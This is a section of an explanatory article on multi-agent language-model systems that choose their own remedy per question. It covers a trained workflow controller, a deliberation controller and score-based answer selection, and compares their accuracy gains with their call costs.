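### Systems that choose a remedy themselves

A system could learn which of these remedies to use for which question. In *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems*, Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2026) trained a small controller that selects a workflow, tools, a token budget and instructions for the agents for each question. The workflows range from a single direct answer to a vote among several agents or a loop of up to seven model calls in which an evaluator sends the answer back for improvement. Training rewarded the controller for right answers and penalized it for each call.

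With Qwen2.5-7B as the underlying model, the controller succeeded on 18% of a set of airline customer-service tasks, compared with 9% for the same model using tools on a similar budget. But the controller makes its choice from the question alone, before there is an answer. Although it can learn that a certain type of question needs a vote, it can't use signs that a particular answer is wrong.

*Learning Adaptive Deliberation Control for Reliable Recognition with Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) tested a controller for discussions between agents. Across 500 attempts at financial questions, the controlled system was right on 92 that a model answering directly got wrong, and wrong on 25 that the model got right. On legal questions, the corresponding counts were 22 and 42. The direct answers came from a newer version of the model than the discussions used, so the comparison can't show how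 much of either result came from the discussion.

Huang and colleagues used CAGE-CAL's scores to choose which arrangement's answer to trust for each question. Average accuracy was 67.2%, compared with 65.2% for the best fixed arrangement, while choosing the answer with the largest share of votes brought no improvement. Unlike the other two systems, this one examines finished answers, but it needs answers from all five arrangements before it can choose. With 15 agents in each arrangement, that takes about 90 model calls per question for a gain of two percentage points.
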